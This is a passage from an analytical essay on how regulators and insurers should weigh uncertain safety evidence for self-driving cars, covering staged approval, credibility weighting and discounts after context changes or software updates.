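A stricter standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer machine off the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, keep improving and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. In all 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives in the long run,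 partly because Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when they drive more.

The best reply is that the model takes the cars' initial safety as given, while a regulator has to estimate it. A 10 per cent safety advantage is easy to lose. If *m* is 0.9 and 5 per cent of exposure is in unfamiliar conditions, the advantage disappears once the car is 2.9 times as risky as a person in those conditions. Kalra, whose spouse co-founded a self-driving company, acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

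Delay is harder to defend when the machine's measured lead over humans is large, as it is for Waymo's injury crashes. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on an open letter, organized by the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol, that says the safety data have reached a threshold "we cannot responsibly ignore". In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compares American road deaths to losing a plane with more than 100 people on board every day. The letter relies on a study by Waymo's own employees, but its signers also ask every company to report data in a standard way.

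This argument is strong against keeping such cars off the road altogether, but much weaker against keeping them out of snow. In the injury table, the restricted service prevents 76 of the 80 injuries that unrestricted cars would prevent if they worked well in all conditions.

### How a discount shrinks

Even a justified discount should shrink as direct evidence comes in, as the Beta example showed for flooded junctions. But that evidence is hard to get safely, and a restriction can keep it from being gathered. If a fleet is kept out of snow because little is known about how it drives there, it can't build up a record in snow.

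Aviation shows one way to act on limited evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that test pilots might make about 1,000 flights before regulators approve an aircraft type, which may then make a hundred million or more. The tests can't support confidence in all of those flights, but regulators at first need confidence only in, say, the first six months with a small fleet. If those months go well, the added experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

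A formula shows why the steps have to be small. If an assessor starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely, then after *n* flights without a failure the chance that the next *k* will also be free of failures is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

After 1,000 such flights, that is 91 per cent for the next 100 but only 0.1 per cent for the next million. Good evidence about the design justifies a more favourable starting point, and therefore larger steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues applied the same approach to automated vehicles. A company could start by running a few cars in light snow with people at the wheel.

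Insurers use a similar method to decide how far to trust a city's own crash record. Jang calculated a weight of 12 per cent for Austin's record, which covered about 7 million miles, and gave the other 88 per cent to the average for all four cities. Phoenix's record covered about 47 million miles and had a weight of 46 per cent. Austin's own rate was 10.2 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.6, so the estimate for Austin was 6.1. This method limits how much a few unlucky crashes in a new city count against a company, and it also keeps the company from claiming too much after a lucky start.

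### When it should return

A discount should return when the old evidence becomes less relevant, and only to that extent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the usual choice between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their example is a car whose software stays the same from winter to summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of its driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no riskier. The assessor is also 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 situation in 10,000.

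Many probability distributions fit those beliefs. For each one, the method calculates how confident the assessor should be that the car fails in at most 1 summer situation in 1,000, and it reports the lowest result. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the lowest confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to 89.9 per cent. By their estimate, those 1,000 winter situations can replace about 120 in summer, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving raises the confidence by less and less.

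The example moves the car into easier conditions. If the car moved from summer to winter instead, an assessor could hardly be 90 per cent confident that the new season was no riskier, so the old record should count for less. The calculation also assumes that the car has never failed, which isn't true of any large fleet.

Software updates are another reason to bring back a discount. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. The size of the new discount should depend on what the update changed. A new way of predicting other road users' intentions, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus failures, calls for much more caution than a change to the music controls.

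Incidents can also justify another review when nobody has changed anything. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that makers revise the argument for a vehicle's safety after relevant incidents, breaches of safety indicators or new standards.

If every update brought back the full discount, companies would have a reason to put off repairs. Rerunning old cases and approving updates in advance can both keep the discount small. Similar rules already apply to airline pilots. A pilot with thousands of safe hours still has to train and pass a test before flying a different type of airliner, but doesn't have to relearn how to fly.
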